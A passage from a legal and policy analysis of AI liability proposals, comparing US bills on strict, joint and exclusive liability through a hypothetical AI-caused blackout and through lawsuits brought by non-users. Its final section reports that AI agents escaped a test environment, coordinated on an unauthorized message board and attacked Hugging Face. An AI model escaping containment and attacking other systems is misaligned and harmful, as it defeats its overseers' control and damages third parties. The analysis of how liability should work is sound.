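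The Trump America AI Act, a draft by Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, takes a similar approach. Barnes & Thornburg reports that it would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, and that it covers financial harm. It could therefore cover much of the $4 billion. Developers and deployers that both contributed to the harm would be jointly and severally liable.

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, written by Tsalidis, lets victims sue even more defendants. It makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for a defective model, each only if its own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The families could therefore collect all their damages from the utility if it had helped to cause the blackout. This is nearly the opposite of exclusive liability, although Tsalidis also wrote the ARCH Act, which exempts those companies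 from its own strict liability.

Two details of this bill would help the families. When deciding whether the model was defective, the court must consider whether a person could realistically have stopped it in time, so an emergency switch that no one could have used in practice would not protect the developer. The developer must also keep test results and logs for at least six years after release, and if it can't produce them, the court may assume that they would have hurt its case. The developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had altered the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably foresee. But routine fine-tuning and prompting don't count as such an alteration, so the integrator's ordinary work on the agent would not give the developer this defense.

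### Federal duties, preemption and shields

Senate negotiators have discussed a different kind of rule, a duty of care for developers of the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on the proposal. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and a developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September 2026.

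A duty of care doesn't by itself compensate anyone. The senators debated letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would let the government act before a blackout. After one, the families might cite a breach of the federal duty as evidence of negligence, because state courts often treat violations of safety statutes that way.

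The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, as would the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Trahan, Republican representative Jay Obernolte and others. The Act would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026).

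If a federal law preempted a state's ARCH Act without replacing it, and ordinary negligence law survived, the families, hospitals and householders would go from a nearly certain $2 billion to an expected $830 million. Federal preemption clauses often leave general tort law alone, but a state statute written only for frontier developers would be an obvious target. The final federal text could prevent this loss by preserving state claims for compensation, provided that the protection covers statutes as well as judge-made law.

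Other bills would protect developers directly. The RISE Act, which Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, concerns AI that "learned professionals" such as doctors use to serve their clients. A developer that meets the bill's conditions would be immune when a professional's use of its product leads to an error. The bill would override state claims against an immune developer, except for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and uses outside professional work. This would shift liability from the developer to the professional. If a licensed engineer at the utility had been using the agent, the model's developer might try to claim this immunity against the families.

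Illinois's SB 3444 would have a clearer effect. The blackout's $1.6 billion of property damage would cross the bill's threshold for catastrophic harm, so a developer that met the bill's conditions would owe nothing. Victims could recover only the integrator's $50 million and whatever they could prove against the utility. The developer would have less protection if the damage were $900 million, which is backward, because developers should bear more responsibility when the danger is greater.

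*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) calls immunity of this kind the "carrot", which a company earns by accepting duties such as outside audits. The "stick" is ordinary tort liability, and the "net" is a no-fault compensation scheme. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some state bills protect companies that follow a recognized risk management framework, while others would treat AI as a product or make developers and deployers jointly liable. Conditional immunity can improve safety if the audits are demanding, but Illinois mainly requires published reports, and it gives victims nothing in exchange for the claims they lose.

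### No bill combines strictness with exclusivity

None of these proposals is known to combine strict liability with a bar on suing anyone but the developer, or to require the developer to carry insurance for the harm.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Strict? | Exclusive? | Capped? | Insured? | Open to third parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's rule | Academic proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
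| ARCH Act | Model bill for states | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, and users |
| Product liability model bill | Model bill for states | Partly; needs a defect | No | No | No | Yes, and users |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate | Partly; needs a defect | Partly; deployers may leave if the developer can pay | No | No | Yes, and users |
| Trump America AI Act | Draft | Partly | No | None known | None known | Yes, and users |
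| CLAIM Act | House discussion draft | Not settled | None known | None known | None known | Yes |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Introduced in the Senate | No | No | None known | None known | Yes, for hacking |
| Senate duty of care | In negotiation | No | No | None known | None known | Mainly government enforcement |
| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft | No | No | None known | None known | Mainly government enforcement |
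| RISE Act | Introduced in the Senate | No; gives immunity | No; shields the developer | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 3444 | State bill | No; gives immunity | No; shields the developer | No | No | Only for intent, recklessness or missing reports |

Adding the AI LEAD Act's dismissal rule to the ARCH Act would be a simple way to combine the two. In the blackout, the court would then dismiss the utility and the integrator only after the developer showed proof of $5 billion in insurance and assets.

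Any federal bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and are preparing legislation on testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Their bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. He has resisted new safety rules but favors holding companies responsible under existing law, so a liability bill may have a better chance than a licensing system.

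### What developers, insurers and campaigners want

Developers have mostly asked for federal safety rules and protection from varying state laws. OpenAI backed the Illinois bill. After declining to send Sam Altman to Hawley's September hearing, the company told Roll Call that it wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". The day before the hearing, AI executives signed commitments at the White House that make each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Trump called the document only "morally binding", which wouldn't help the families in court.

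Anthropic has proposed a federal safety bill that defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*). These thresholds are close to those in California's SB 53. If Congress adopted them for safety planning, it would probably reuse them in a later liability statute, and the blackout would qualify because of its property damage.

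Insurers are already limiting their exposure to AI claims, and a bill that made the integrator or the utility jointly liable for $6 billion would give them more reason to withdraw. Exclusive liability would suit them better, but only if the statute also capped the amount. It is a little surprising that no bill combines exclusive liability with a cap.

Most campaigners for more liability have concentrated on products liability. The Tech Justice Law Project has endorsed the AI LEAD Act, and the Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* praises the bill for placing responsibility on AI companies, citing parents whose children died after conversations with chatbots. Unlike the woman at the bus stop, those children used the product, so nobody disputes which company made it, and a defect is a natural way to describe what went wrong.

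The case for a separate rule on third parties has come more from lawyers and security experts. At Hawley's hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. He said that state tort law could adapt to AI, but that criminal hacking laws, which Congress wrote with human defendants in mind, often require proof of intent. If an AI agent breaks into a network, prosecutors may find no person who intended the break-in.

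### Lawsuits by people who never used the model

Most injury suits against AI developers come from users or their families, as in *Garcia* and *Raine*. The few from outsiders show how differently the fault requirement can work.

The fullest ruling on fault comes from a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. Walters hadn't used the program. In 2025 a Georgia trial judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was even negligent. Walters had argued that a careful company wouldn't release a system that invents false statements about people. The judge rejected that argument because it would have made OpenAI liable however much care it took.

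Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about this argument over releasing a model, and the judge's ruling fits Weil's description of the law. Negligence covered the developer's precautions but not its decision to offer an imperfect model. The ruling has limited weight because it comes from one trial court, and Walters would have lost anyway, since the journalist hadn't believed the claim and Walters had suffered no damage. The Constitution also restricts defamation liability without fault, so even a strict liability statute might not have helped him.

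Two cases about violence are closer to the families' position. In August 2025 a Connecticut man killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusion that she was plotting against him. The estate claims both negligence and strict products liability, so it doesn't have to guess which theory a court will accept. It knows about some of the conversations because the son had posted them online, and it says OpenAI refused to hand over the rest. Getting the evidence is as much of an obstacle for the estate as the fault requirement, and strict liability alone would not make the evidence available.

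In the other case, the evidence of fault came out early. OpenAI had banned the account of the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Its staff had considered alerting the police but had not done so. The family of a wounded girl sued the company the next month. They can name a specific decision that somebody at OpenAI made, so they can describe a breach without explaining how the model works. The blackout victims could point to such a decision only if the developer's records showed one.

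Another case shows how easily a company can dispute whether someone is a third party. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI after people used its Grok model to make sexualized pictures of her. She hadn't asked for the pictures, but she had an account on X, the social network where they appeared. xAI filed its own suit in Texas, arguing that the terms she had accepted as a user of X required her to sue there. A statute for third parties should therefore count someone as a user only if they were using the model in the events that caused the harm. Otherwise many of the families in the blackout might count as users because they had once signed up for a chatbot.

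The incident with the strongest facts so far for a third-party claim has led to hearings and bills but no reported judgment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No integrator or customer was involved between the two companies. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports METR's finding that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had carried out the attack. OpenAI had built the test environment, was the only company running the agents, and publicly acknowledged what they had done.

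Hugging Face could make a good negligence case on those facts, because a jury might infer carelessness from the escape itself. Strict liability would save it some money but probably wouldn't change who won. In the blackout, whether most victims were paid at all would depend on strict liability, because without it the developer could blame an integrator that had only $50 million.
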